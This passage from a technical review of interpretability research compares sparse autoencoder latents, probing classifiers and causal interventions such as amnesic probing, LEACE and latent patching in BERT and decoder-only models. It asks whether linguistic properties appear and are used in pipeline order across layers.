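| The actor will see the chef | actor, chef, subject, object | actor as subject, chef as object |
| The chef will see the actor | actor, chef, subject, object | chef as subject, actor as object |

A dictionary could still have a general latent for subjects. If $\bar f$ is the average filler, then

$$f_{\text{actor}} \otimes r_{\text{subj}} = \bar f \otimes r_{\text{subj}} + (f_{\text{actor}} - \bar f) \otimes r_{\text{subj}}.$$

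The first term is the same for every subject, so its direction would mean "subject". But a dictionary with a latent for that direction needs two active latents for each subject, one for each term, while a dictionary with a latent for "actor as subject" needs only one. SAE training rewards using few latents at a time, so it favours combined latents such as "actor as subject" or "dog as subject". No dictionary has room for every noun in every position, so rarer nouns may have to share a latent such as "person as subject". A probe could still recover "subject" by adding up many such latents.

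Zhang and McCoy tested the proposal on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. The filler-role formula explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. It explained over 60% in three decoder-only models, where they used the vector at the final full stop. They then trained SAEs on these vectors and looked for latents that match combinations such as "actor as subject". They scored each match by the probability that the latent is more active on a sentence with the combination than on one without it.

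| Model | Ordinary SAE | SAE trained with the combinations as labels |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 99.99% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| OLMo2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% |

In the decoder-only models, the ordinary SAEs come close to the combinations. The match is worst in ModernBERT, the tested model most closely related to BERT, although the SAE there reconstructs 98% of the variance. That SAE must have divided the vectors up differently.

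The experiment can't show that combined latents are more common than general ones. Zhang and McCoy chose the combinations in advance, and every sentence in their data has a subject, so a general latent for subjects would always be active and couldn't distinguish one sentence from another. They also didn't compare SAEs across layers. Their argument is strongest for vectors that hold information about several words, such as the one at the full stop. At the word "actor" itself there is only one main filler, so separate latents for "actor" and "subject" would leave no doubt that "actor" is the subject.

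No study appears to have compared SAE latents with a full set of dependency labels at every layer of a decoder-only model. Dictionary studies have found latents sensitive to a dependency, but they haven't established whether these appear in earlier or later layers than latents for entities or roles.

### Named entities

Andrylie and colleagues mention latents for country names in three languages: "Thailand" in Thai (layer 5), "Brazil" in Portuguese (layer 7) and "Pakistan" in Hindi (layer 10). Their selection rule makes it doubtful that these lower- and middle-layer latents represent entities. To be selected, the Thai latent had to be active in at least 98% of the Thai examples, and "Thailand" can't plausibly occur in nearly all of them. The label describes only the latent's strongest activations, and Andrylie and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations tend to miss weaker ones.

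Semantic fields such as "musician" resemble entity types, and Boggust and colleagues found that fields become more common with depth. This would fit the late gains that Tenney and colleagues found for entities in BERT. But the count of fields also includes colours, flowers and every other area of meaning, and Boggust and colleagues don't report entity types separately.

A proper comparison would also have to allow for the missing right-hand context. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", an example from Tenney and colleagues, a latent for broadcasters could appear only at "today" or later. A search restricted to the first word of each name would therefore miss it at every layer.

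### Semantic roles

There appears to be no layer-by-layer SAE study of semantic roles, meaning who did what to whom. Jing and colleagues tested other semantic properties, including causality and simile.

Under the filler-role account, latents for roles, if they exist, would often include content, as in "animal as agent". *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) groups sentence vectors by such combinations, for example animals as ARG0 or water as ARG1. The vectors come from variational autoencoders, which compress a whole sentence into a small representation, so the results are not evidence about sparse latents or layers.

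Semantic roles are harder to locate in a decoder-only model than in BERT because each position has access only to the words up to that point. At the first word of "Mary pushed John" and "Mary was pushed by John", the model has seen only "Mary", so no layer can represent her as agent in one sentence and patient in the other. That information can appear at the verb or later, and combined latents are most likely there because those positions already represent other words. A search for a single "agent" latent on the agent's own words, which are the words edge probing uses, could therefore find nothing even if the model handles roles well.

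### Coreference

Coreference is a relation between two positions, but an SAE decomposes one vector at a time. The edge probe receives the vectors at both "Disney" and "it" and can compare them. A latent at "it" can only represent something about "it", for example that it refers to a company. If the same latent is active at "Disney", a probe could link the two words and score well even if the dictionary has no latent for coreference.

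Jing and colleagues include anaphors, words that refer back to something earlier, among their linguistic properties. Their published averages cover groups of properties, so we can't tell from them how deep in the model the anaphor latents are. A latent for anaphors could also respond to pronouns in general without representing what each one refers to. No SAE study appears to have tested which layer links a pronoun to the right antecedent.

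Researchers could test this with existing dictionaries. In the sentence about Disney, they could count at each layer how many of the latents active at "it" are also active at "Disney" and how many are also active at "thing", the other possible antecedent, and repeat this over an annotated corpus. The lowest layer at which the overlap favours the correct antecedent would correspond to the layer where coreference becomes recoverable. The test can use a decoder-only model, because both possible antecedents come before the pronoun. Each comparison uses a single layer, so researchers wouldn't have to match latents between dictionaries.

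### Topic and grammar in the same layer

Even if latents move from form to meaning with depth, a single layer can hold both kinds of information. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) found both in layer 8 of Pythia-160M and in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each well inside its model.

They start from the observation that the topic of a text changes slowly while grammar changes from word to word. A passage about photosynthesis remains about photosynthesis for many tokens, but "plural noun" applies only to some of them. They therefore reserve 20% of the latents for slowly changing information. These latents have to reconstruct the vector as well as possible on their own, and the remaining 80% help with what is left. An additional term in the training loss applies only to the first group:

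$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)} - \dots$$

Here $z_t^{(i)}$ holds the activations of the first group at token $t$ of text $i$, $s$ is the cosine similarity, and $N$ is the number of texts in a training batch. The term is small when the activations at a token resemble those at the previous token of the same text and differ from those in other texts. The omitted part makes the same comparison in the other direction.

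Bhalla and colleagues tested the result on exam questions from many subjects. In the first group, activations cluster by subject and question, while in the second they cluster more by part of speech. In a comparable SAE without the additional term, activations cluster mostly by part of speech. Probes predicted subject and question considerably better from the new SAE than from the others, and part of speech almost as well.

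A count of latents by layer depends on how the SAE was trained as well as on the model. At layer 12 of Gemma, one method yields mostly grammatical latents, while the other yields a substantial group for topics from the same vectors. If an ordinary SAE finds few semantic latents in the middle of a model, the training objective may be responsible.

"Semantic" here means the topic of a passage, which none of the edge-probing tasks measures, so the split doesn't match the pipeline's boundary between syntax and semantics. A semantic role applies to one phrase and changes with the next, so the additional term would push it into the group that Bhalla and colleagues call syntactic. Their method also imposes the split during training, so although it shows that both kinds of information can be separated at one layer, the model itself may not keep them apart.

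### From the word just read to the word to come

Dictionary results match the probing results on one broad boundary. Latents for single words and their forms are more prominent in the lower layers, while patterns involving several words or a whole class of words are more prominent in the higher layers. Yun and colleagues found the same boundary in BERT, so it doesn't depend on the type of model. Above this boundary, no dictionary result shows dependencies appearing before semantic roles, or semantic roles before coreference.

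In the upper layers of decoder-only models, some latents also align with the words the model is about to predict, a role that has no place in the pipeline order. In Llama 3.1 8B, these latents become more common with depth. Andrylie and colleagues saw a related change when they compared their latents with Llama 3.2 1B's output vectors. Latents from shallow layers matched generic tokens, often in English or a mixture of languages, while latents from deeper layers increasingly matched tokens of their own language. Latents shared by at least nine of the 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, and those shared by two to eight mostly in the middle to late layers. They take this to support an account in which the model converts words into a representation common to many languages, processes it, and then converts the result back into words of one language.

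On this account, the upper layers return to individual words. Tenney and colleagues' method could hardly have shown this, because all their labels describe the text that BERT has read and their cumulative probes can still use every lower layer. If the top layers shifted to preparing the output, the scores would stop rising or fall slightly, as they sometimes did in the last one or two layers. De Vries and colleagues came closer to the idea when they suggested that the later layers of multilingual BERT turn general representations back into word pieces.

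The difference may still come from the models, since Llama predicts a new word at every position and BERT does so only at the masks. Liu and Deng's measure could be applied to BERT because it requires only a dictionary for each layer and the model's input and output vectors. If BERT's upper layers also have latents aligned with output words, the next step would be to check whether they are active mainly at the masks.

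## Does the model use a linguistic property at the layer where it can be read?

Probes and dictionaries both find part of speech at many depths, but only an intervention can show at which layers the model needs it to predict words. With probes, researchers remove the directions that a classifier relies on, and with dictionaries, they switch latents off or replace their activations with those from another sentence.

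### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from the vectors of BERT-base with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors at a layer.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, this means replacing each vector $x$ with $x - (w \cdot x)\,w$, which leaves nothing along $w$.
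3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, because other directions usually still carry the property. Repeat until accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered vectors and measure how often it predicts the right word.
5. As a control, remove the same number of random directions and measure again.

If removing random directions lowers accuracy as much as removing the property's directions, the test gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues attached the correct labels to the altered vectors and retrained the output step. Accuracy should recover if it fell because the property was removed.

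The tests used two kinds of input. With masked input, a mask symbol hides the word, as in BERT's training, and BERT predicts 57% of words correctly. With unmasked input, the word is visible, so BERT only has to reproduce it, and it gets 94% right. The table shows the unmasked results after removal at the final layer.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
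|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information does not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries by the layer where the probe finds them. Coarse part of speech and entities do matter, since removing them hurts performance far more than removing random directions.

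The result for dependencies is much less clear, although Elazar and colleagues count them among the important properties. BERT-base's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing any 738 directions leaves almost nothing to predict from. With masked input, accuracy falls to 4.67% whether or not the removed directions are random.

Removing part of speech reduces accuracy mostly on function words. With masked input, accuracy falls from 82% to 17% on determiners but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Many errors replace a function word with a content word, such as "rotate" for "and". This pattern would be expected if the method removed part of speech, because knowing that a word is a determiner leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

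### Where removal hurts most

Elazar and colleagues then removed properties at earlier layers and let the remaining layers run on the altered vectors. They left out dependencies and fine-grained part of speech because removing them requires removing too many directions. For each layer, they compared accuracy after removing the property with accuracy after removing random directions. The largest differences came at these layers.

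| Property | Unmasked input | Masked input |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | Layer 11 (40.99 points) | Around layer 3, and layer 12 |
| Named entities | Layer 11 (31.09 points) | Layer 4 |
| Start of a phrase | Not stated | Layers 5 and 7 |
| End of a phrase | Not stated | Layer 6 |

With unmasked input, a probe predicts coarse part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but BERT depends on part of speech most near the top. Elazar and colleagues contrast this with the published pipeline order, which puts part of speech early. BERT's dependence on entity information also peaks late, which they consider consistent with the pipeline. The agreement is loose, because entities and part of speech peak at the same layer here, whereas the published order puts entities between part of speech and semantic roles.

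With masked input, part of speech first peaks slightly before entities, as the pipeline order would suggest. Phrase boundaries come after entities, although the pipeline order puts constituents first. The comparison is indirect because Tenney and colleagues probed unmasked text, and nobody appears to have repeated their full suite of probes at masked positions.

The late peak doesn't contradict the results of Tenney and colleagues, who measured where information becomes recoverable. The method of Elazar and colleagues can't show which layers are responsible for processing a property either, although they claim it does. Because information persists in the residual stream, removing part of speech at layer 11 could hurt performance even if a much lower layer had computed it.

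Removal at a lower layer may also do little harm because later layers restore the lost information. Elazar and colleagues checked this by training new probes on the layers above. On coarse part of speech with unmasked input, these probes score only 6 to 13 points below normal after removal at any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below after removal at higher layers. The altered vector probably still identifies the word, so later layers can recompute its part of speech if enough of them remain. Layer 11 may therefore stand out partly because only one layer follows it.

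At a masked position, the model has no word from which to recover the part of speech. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech at layer 2, probes on the later layers scored between 33% and 42%, little better than the 32% from always guessing the most common tag. Without this removal, a probe can predict part of speech accurately at masked positions only in the last few layers. The removal therefore does the most damage at a depth where the property is still hard to read, possibly because BERT needs the partial information there to narrow down the missing word.

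### Removing less

INLP removes so many directions that it can easily damage other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared it with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of words with that label. LEACE, from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, makes the smallest change that leaves no linear relation between the vectors $X$ and the labels $Z$:

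$$\min_r \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(X) - X \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(r(X), Z) = 0,$$

where $r$ is a linear map plus a constant. The table gives BERT's word accuracy on unmasked input, with the result of removing the property before the slash and the random control after it.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
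| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In this repetition, removing random directions does more damage than removing the ones INLP finds for two of the three properties. With the gentler methods, removing the property always does more damage than random removal, so BERT appears to use dependency labels, which the original experiment couldn't establish. But the effects are much smaller. Removing coarse part of speech does 4 to 7 points more damage than the control, compared with 28 in the original. The 40.99 points at layer 11 are probably too high for the same reason.

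The evidence supports the position of the peak better than its height. Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT-base at one layer at a time, again with unmasked input. LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions, compared with LEACE's 17. Elazar and colleagues had found the INLP peak at layer 11 with a slightly different set of tags, so the location of the INLP peak isn't stable.

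Random directions are also a weak control. The directions that separate nouns from determiners may account for much more of the variation between vectors than an average direction does. If so, removing them would change the vectors more, and could hurt predictions even if BERT made no particular use of grammatical categories. A stricter control would remove other directions that account for the same amount of variation.

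### Decoder-only models

LEACE changes so little that Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer of LLaMA and Pythia at once. In LLaMA 7B, removing part of speech at every layer raises the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal leaves it at 0.69. Decoder-only models therefore use part of speech, but intervening at all layers at once can't show which layers depend on it.

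Removing information about grammatical categories raises the loss of Pythia 6.9B from 0.64 to 3.57, above the 2.66 from predicting each token by its overall frequency. A model that had lost only this information should still be able to use frequency, so the removal must have disrupted something else.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) compares layers in Llama 3.1 8B by disabling the negative inputs to a selected 1% of neurons, four layers at a time. Errors on two sets of grammar tests rise most when the four layers are near the bottom. Disabling these inputs in the first four layers raises the error on negative polarity items (words such as "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context) by 20%. The paper presents these results as agreeing with Tenney and colleagues, but grammar tests alone can't show that syntax comes before anything else. All later layers depend on the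 lowest ones, so damage there could hurt semantic tests just as much.

### Patching latents

Dictionaries allow a narrower intervention. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They used separate SAEs for the residual stream and for the output of each attention and MLP component. Each test uses two inputs that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A score $m$ measures the model's preference for one verb form:

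$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is}).$$

To patch a latent, they run the model on "The teacher" but set the latent's activation to the value it has for "The teachers". The indirect effect of the latent is the resulting change in $m$:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

If $m$ rises from −3 to −1 after patching, the indirect effect is 2, and the latent accounts for a large part of the preference. Ablation instead sets the activation to zero or to its average. Patching is more specific because it changes only what differs between the two inputs. For example, "teacher" and "teachers" are both nouns, so patching between them can show whether the model uses number but not whether it uses the category of noun.

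There are too many latents to patch one by one, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient of $m$ by the change in activation, but it underestimates the effects in the lowest layers, which would bias a comparison between layers. They therefore average the gradient over ten points between the two activations, which is considerably more accurate in those layers.

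The latents with the largest effects form a circuit. To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average and calculate its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

$M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything set to its average, so a faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full preference. About 100 nodes explain more than half of the preference in Pythia, and about 500 do in Gemma. Explaining half with neurons takes around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Early components respond to particular words, which differ between the examples used to find the circuit and those used to test it. Marks and colleagues therefore leave out the first third of the circuit when they measure faithfulness, so the figures provide little information about the depth where the pipeline order places part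 of speech.

The comparison with neurons is also uneven because the latent circuits include error nodes, the parts of vectors that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Error nodes can contain anything, and removing those of the residual stream severely disrupts the model. These figures may also overstate the size of neuron circuits. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) cites *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) as showing that circuits of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits of latents.

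Marks and colleagues examined smaller circuits by hand for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". The final verb must agree with "girls", although "teacher" is closer. Both models use latents for whether the noun is singular or plural, for the beginning and end of the clause in between, and for the form of the upcoming verb.

| What the latents represent | Pythia-70M (layers 0–5) | Gemma 2 2B (layers 0–25) |
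|---|---|---|
| Number of the noun | Embeddings to layer 4 | Layers 0–22 |
| Beginning or end of the clause | Layers 2–3 | From the lower layers to well above the middle |
| Number of the current noun phrase, at each of its words | None reported | Layers 11–18 |
| Form of the coming verb | Layers 4–5 | Layers 16–25 |

In Pythia, this looks like a progression from the form of a word to sentence structure and then to the output. In Gemma, the latents for number and for clause boundaries overlap across most of the model. Information that merely persists gets a new latent in each layer's SAE, and each of those latents can have an effect, so the wide ranges don't mean that Gemma keeps computing whether "girls" is plural up to layer 22.

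These circuits have 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and a faithfulness of only 0.21 in both. The layer ranges therefore account for about a fifth of the preference for the correct verb, and the rest could depend on latents at other depths. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* uses a different search, which learns which latents to keep, to study agreement in a larger Gemma model. According to its summary, this search finds smaller circuits that explain more of the behaviour.

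Marks and colleagues also tested whether removing latents for one property leaves other information intact. They trained a classifier on Pythia's vectors to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced set, it predicted gender with 87.4% accuracy and profession with only 61.9%. After they zeroed 55 latents they judged irrelevant to profession, gender fell to 54.0% and profession rose to 88.5%. Removing 55 random latents changed neither figure by more than 0.1 points. Removing latents can therefore remove one property and leave a closely correlated one usable, at least when people choose the latents by hand for a single task.

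### A circuit that moves during training

Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement during the training of Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, and across ten training runs of Pythia-410M. They analyzed MLP neurons and attention heads rather than latents, using sentences of the form "The keys to the cabinet are".

They measure a model's preference for the correct verb as a gap $G$ in log probability. $G^b$ is the gap on the original sentence, and $G^s$ is the gap for the same verb on the version with the other subject. $G^{\text{avg}}$ is the gap on the original sentence when the circuit has average activations, and $G^{\text{swap}}$ is the gap on that sentence when the circuit has the activations from the other version.

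$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{G^b - G^{\text{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{G^b - G^{\text{swap}}}{G^b - G^s}.$$

At the end of training, a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head accounts for most of the effect in Pythia-1B. The gap is 3.48 on the original sentence and −3.48 on the other version. Averaging the circuit's activations reduces the gap to 0.76, which removes 78% of it (necessity). Swapping them with those from the other version changes the gap to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to −3.48 (sufficiency).

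In this circuit, the subject's number can be read from its own form at the bottom of the model, but it reaches the position where the model needs it only near the top. Ten of the neurons are at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and most respond to plural nouns. A head in layer 13 then carries the number to the position before the verb, where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the prediction. Yao and colleagues left the MLP in layer 0 out of the circuit because removing it damages the whole model, though they suspect that it first constructs the representation of number.

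After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model already chose the right verbs in 99.0% of pairs, and two heads in layer 15 carried the grammatical number. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 mainly carried it, and this remained so to the end, when accuracy was 94.8%. In all ten runs of the smaller model, the set of the three most important heads also changed between step 2,000 and the end. The layer where a model uses a property can therefore change while its behaviour hardly changes, so a difference of one or two layers between two properties may depend on when training stopped.

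### Several pipeline steps in one model

No study appears to have removed latents for several pipeline steps at every layer of one model. Elazar and colleagues come closest. They tested part of speech, entities and phrase boundaries in BERT-base, but they removed directions learned by classifiers instead of latents, and their layer results don't cover dependencies, semantic roles or coreference. Marks and colleagues intervened on latents, but for syntax they tested only agreement. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on circuits for semantic roles, so this kind of work is beginning to extend beyond agreement.

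Part of the difficulty is deciding which latents to remove. In Llama, Bondielli and colleagues needed 34 latents to cover nearly all nouns at layer 30. Removing one would probably change little because the others would still be active, but removing all 34 would also affect words that aren't nouns. Similarly, removing a latent that combines a word with its role, such as "actor as subject", takes away information about both.

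*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* describes an experiment that removes average vectors for sentence structure or for meaning, then tests for both kinds of information. Removing structure makes it harder for a classifier to recover a sentence's sequence of parts of speech, but slightly improves the matching of sentences with their paraphrases. Removing meaning damages the paraphrase matching instead, and removing randomly reassigned averages has little effect. The experiment measures only what remains recoverable, and it reports the best result over all layers. Running the same test at each layer and measuring the effect on the model's own word predictions would show whether removing one pipeline step leaves the others intact.

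## Do sparse dictionaries avoid the weaknesses of probes?

Without an intervention, neither a probe nor a dictionary can show that a model uses a property. Dictionaries do seem to avoid two other weaknesses of probes. Probes find only properties that someone has already labelled, and they can learn part of the task themselves instead of reading the answer from the layer. SAE training uses only the model's vectors, with no labels or task. But to say at which layer a latent for verbs appears, a researcher must first decide which latents represent verbs, and many of the difficulties arise from that decision.

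### Naming the latents

One way to decide what a latent represents is to use annotated text. Bondielli and colleagues chose their part-of-speech latents by training classifiers on tagged words, so they could only find groups for the 17 tags they started with. The alternative is to have a language model describe each latent from texts that activate it. This can reveal a pattern that nobody had listed, but the description may be wrong.

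*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Gemma 2 9B of latents that predict something their descriptions don't mention. One latent picks out the Italian items in a dataset about countries almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, where 0.5 is chance. Its automatic description says it responds to the names of researchers and scientific authors, so anyone who searched the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. Another latent, described as responding to strings of numbers, separates headlines from Barack Obama's presidency from other headlines with an AUC of 0.782. This description may be accurate, and the latent probably follows some detail of the text that correlates with the date. A count of latents per layer based on descriptions can contain both kinds of error.

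### Untrained models as a control

Hewitt and Liang gave probes random labels to see how well a probe can score without any linguistic structure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the corresponding test on dictionaries. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but kept the text and the method the same. Then they trained SAEs on the vectors at different layers. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activate them.

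A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so any score its latents get must come from the text, the architecture and the scoring method. The experiment therefore serves as a control task. Jawahar and colleagues used an untrained BERT in the same way to check their probes. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for the trained model. In Pythia 6.9B the two curves overlap across the layers, but in the smallest models the trained version did better.

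This is probably because a random network still starts from the same vector whenever it reads "brand". An SAE can therefore have a latent that is active on "brand", and "the word brand" describes that latent well. In another condition, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, and the scores fell to about chance.

To see whether the latents differ in kind, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one spreads over the vocabulary:

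$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v),$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$. A latent that is active only on "brand" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rises with depth. In the random ones it tends to be lower, and the latents don't become more complex from layer to layer.

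This is good evidence for the broad move from single words to wider patterns, because the trend disappears when the model has learned nothing. It is weaker evidence that the upper latents are abstract, since the condition with fresh random embeddings also had high entropy at every layer.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One baseline freezes the directions at their random starting values, another freezes the encoder at its random starting values, and a third lets the directions move only a limited distance. The table gives the paper's summary figures, mainly from Gemma 2 2B.

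| Test | Ordinary SAE | Baselines with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits of the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline with limited movement is only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but this still allows a component of up to 0.6 along something learned, and the encoder trains freely. Even so, the differences are so small that a good score on these tests can't establish that an SAE has found the model's own units.

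### Classifiers built on latents

If latents corresponded to natural units, a classifier that used them should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, ranging from grammaticality to which sport an athlete plays. They took the last token's vector from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them.

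The baselines were five ordinary classifiers on the raw vectors, including logistic regression and an MLP. In most conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with the SAE-based probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the results on test data. This prevents a method from being chosen because of a lucky test score.

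| Condition | What they varied | Result with SAE-based probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, with a slightly lower average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | No gain over logistic regression |
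| Changed test texts | Translation or altered names, on eight datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

In a comparison on single tokens, SAE-based probes outperformed the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines could also combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

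A latent can fail because it is too narrow. One for mentions of living rooms identified English sentences with that phrase almost perfectly (AUC 0.99), but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French sentences, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

These results provide little direct evidence about where information lies. The main experiments use a single layer, which Kantamneni and colleagues chose because the ordinary classifiers did best there, and most of the datasets are unrelated to the pipeline's categories. A low score from latents also doesn't mean that the layer lacks the information. The SAE omits part of each vector, and selecting 128 latents omits more. If the omitted part grows or shrinks with depth, scores from latents will rise or fall across layers even where the model's information is constant. A probe on the raw vectors is therefore better for finding where a property is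 recoverable. Whether a latent for the property exists at each layer is a separate question, which the results on the 113 datasets don't settle.

### A verb latent that misses verbs

Counting latents has its own difficulty, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced to the sparsity that SAE training rewards. Their examples concern spelling, but the same argument applies to grammar. Suppose that the vector at "said" is the sum of a direction $v$ shared by all verbs and a direction $s$ specific to "said", with both of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

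$$x = 1\cdot v + 1\cdot s \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{v+s}{\sqrt2}.$$

The first uses a latent for verbs and a latent for "said", with activations that add up to 2. The second uses only a latent for "said", whose direction includes the verb part, with an activation of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second uses one latent instead of two and has a smaller penalty, so training favours it. The general verb latent then does not activate on "said". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

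Splitting is milder than absorption. One latent for verbs might become two in a larger dictionary, one for past forms and one for present forms, which together still cover every verb. Chanin and colleagues found such a pair for words beginning with L, with one latent for lowercase and one for uppercase. Absorption, by contrast, leaves gaps in a latent's coverage that nobody would predict from its description.

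A hypothetical example shows how this affects a depth profile. At layer 5, a single latent is active on every verb in a text. At layer 20, eight frequent verbs that make up 40% of the verb tokens have their own latents, and these have absorbed the verb direction.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active only on verbs | 1 | 9 |
| Verb tokens on which the general latent is active | 100% | 60% |
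| Verb tokens that a linear probe identifies | 100% | 100% |

Verbs seem to become important late if we count latents, but they seem to become less important if we look at the general latent. The probe's score stays the same because $v \cdot x$ is 1 at "said" in both layers, regardless of how the dictionary divides the vector.

Chanin and colleagues found a case of absorption at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent is active on most tokens that begin with "s" but inactive on "short", although a probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for the word "short" is active instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the general latent's is, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the "short" latent that lies along the probe's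 direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect on spelling, so the model's answer had depended on that part.

*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones. Its count excludes cases where the general latent stays weakly active while another latent supplies the rest, which *SAEBench* (2025) reports as common. The absorption rate showed no obvious pattern by layer, which is mildly reassuring for depth profiles. But the measure covers only first letters, and it works only up to layer 17 of 26 because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another position. Absorption could be why Bondielli and colleagues needed so many latents to cover the verbs in Llama, but they didn't test for it.

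A sparse dictionary may have no latent for a rare property. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7–9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The directions each one recovered were mostly the most frequent. The lack of a latent for an uncommon dependency label is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that label.

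### Size, sparsity and seed

Larger dictionaries absorb more, and so do sparser ones. In Gemma, the first-letter latents were precise but missed many words when few latents were active per token. When many were active, they missed fewer words but included wrong ones. The best balance was about 25–50 active latents per token in layers 0–12 and about 50–100 in layers 13–25. Using 35 in every layer would therefore favour the lower half of the model, and using 90 would favour the upper half.

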